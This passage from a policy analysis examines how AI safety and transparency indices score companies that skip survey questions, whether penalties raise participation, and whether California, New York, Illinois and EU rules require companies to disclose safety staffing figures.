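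Penalties can also reward companies for filling in forms. Wan and colleagues write that FMTI scores depend considerably on the effort companies put in. This is mostly acceptable for an index of transparency, because the effort produces disclosures that the public can read, but it is a flaw in an index of safety. FLI's engagement indicator records that a company returned the survey, even if the company left questions blank. In 2026 it therefore treated Google DeepMind, which seems to have skipped several safety questions, the same as OpenAI, which answered most of them. Scoring each answer separately would fix this, but FLI would have to decide what counts as a sufficient answer to each question, as the FMTI team does.

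In 2024 Anthropic probably lost points for not completing the form, even though it had published more about safety than most of its competitors. An index maker can avoid this by accepting a link wherever the linked page answers the question, and marking down only what remains unanswered. Under that rule Anthropic would have lost no points on its published policies but some on the size of its safety team, which its list of teams doesn't show.

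It would also be unfair to penalise a company for leaving a question blank when FLI's instructions allow it. FLI could penalise blanks in a future edition if it announced the rule in advance and let companies answer with a range.

### Whether penalties raise the response rate

The Future of Life Institute justified its 2024 deduction as an incentive for more companies to take part in later editions. Participation rose from two companies to five, but this happened after FLI had apparently dropped the deduction, so the deduction could have helped only if companies remembered it or feared its return.

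The four companies that did not fill in the first survey are the best test of whether the deduction for missing answers gets companies to respond. All four have since returned at least one survey, as they would if the deduction worked. But only OpenAI answered in the next edition, and the other three would probably have responded sooner if they had been reacting to the deduction.

Several other things changed over the same period:

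- FLI more than halved the length of the survey.
- It began to show on the scorecard who had answered, and praised companies by name for taking part.
- The first two editions taught companies that FLI would grade them whether they answered or not.
- Meta reorganised its leadership.
- California passed a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, shortly before Anthropic and Google DeepMind first answered.

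The new law may have influenced the two companies' decision to participate. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and the companies completed the survey in the second half of October. The law covers safety frameworks and whistleblowers, the subjects of more than half of FLI's questions. Companies preparing to comply had to gather much of this material anyway, which would have made the survey easier to answer. This is a guess, because neither company has explained its decision.

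The FMTI does not support the idea that harsher treatment brings in more answers. The share of companies that sent a report fell in 2025, when the team scored six absent companies instead of leaving them all out. But the request was also more demanding that year, and companies may not have known beforehand that the team would score them without a report.

Neither index has tried a penalty on the staffing question itself, so there is no evidence on whether one would bring out a number.

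### Whether the law requires a figure

Grossman argued that if sellers can prove their quality for free and a law against fraud stops them from lying, they will disclose everything, so a law requiring disclosure adds little. AI companies have not disclosed their safety headcounts, so at least one of these premises fails for them, and the case for requiring disclosure is stronger than it would be if the premises held.

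California's SB 53 gives the developers it covers four main duties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). They must publish a framework for managing severe risks, publish a report before they release a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency services office, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. None of these duties requires developers to report a headcount, a budget or a share of computing power. The legislature put off regulating most smaller companies, but it acknowledged in the text reproduced in ETO's *California SB 53* (2025) that their models might one day pose significant catastrophic risks, which might require further legislation.

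New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are very similar to the Californian law in scope and substance, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), with the main exception that Illinois requires outside audits. New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it was removed during months of negotiation in which the industry had heavy influence.

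Illinois's law comes closer than California's to covering safety resourcing, but it still requires no figure. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists internal governance, cybersecurity and outside evaluations among the subjects a company's framework must address. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practice. A company could meet the law's requirements by describing its committees and tests without saying how many people do the work.

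The Illinois audit could still help indirectly, because auditors check whether a company follows its own framework. If a company promised in its framework to devote a certain number of people or a certain share of its computing power to safety research, an auditor would have to check whether it kept that promise. That would supply the verification that FLI lacks, but only for companies that make such a promise.

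The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is the only one of the four to address resources directly. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to give the people responsible for managing severe risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code sets no minimum and does not require companies to publish the amounts, so a signatory could meet the commitment and still leave FLI's question blank.

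California's law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If that covers a safety headcount given to an index maker, a company that inflated its number would risk a state penalty. This would make published figures more believable, but it might also make cautious legal departments less willing to publish them.
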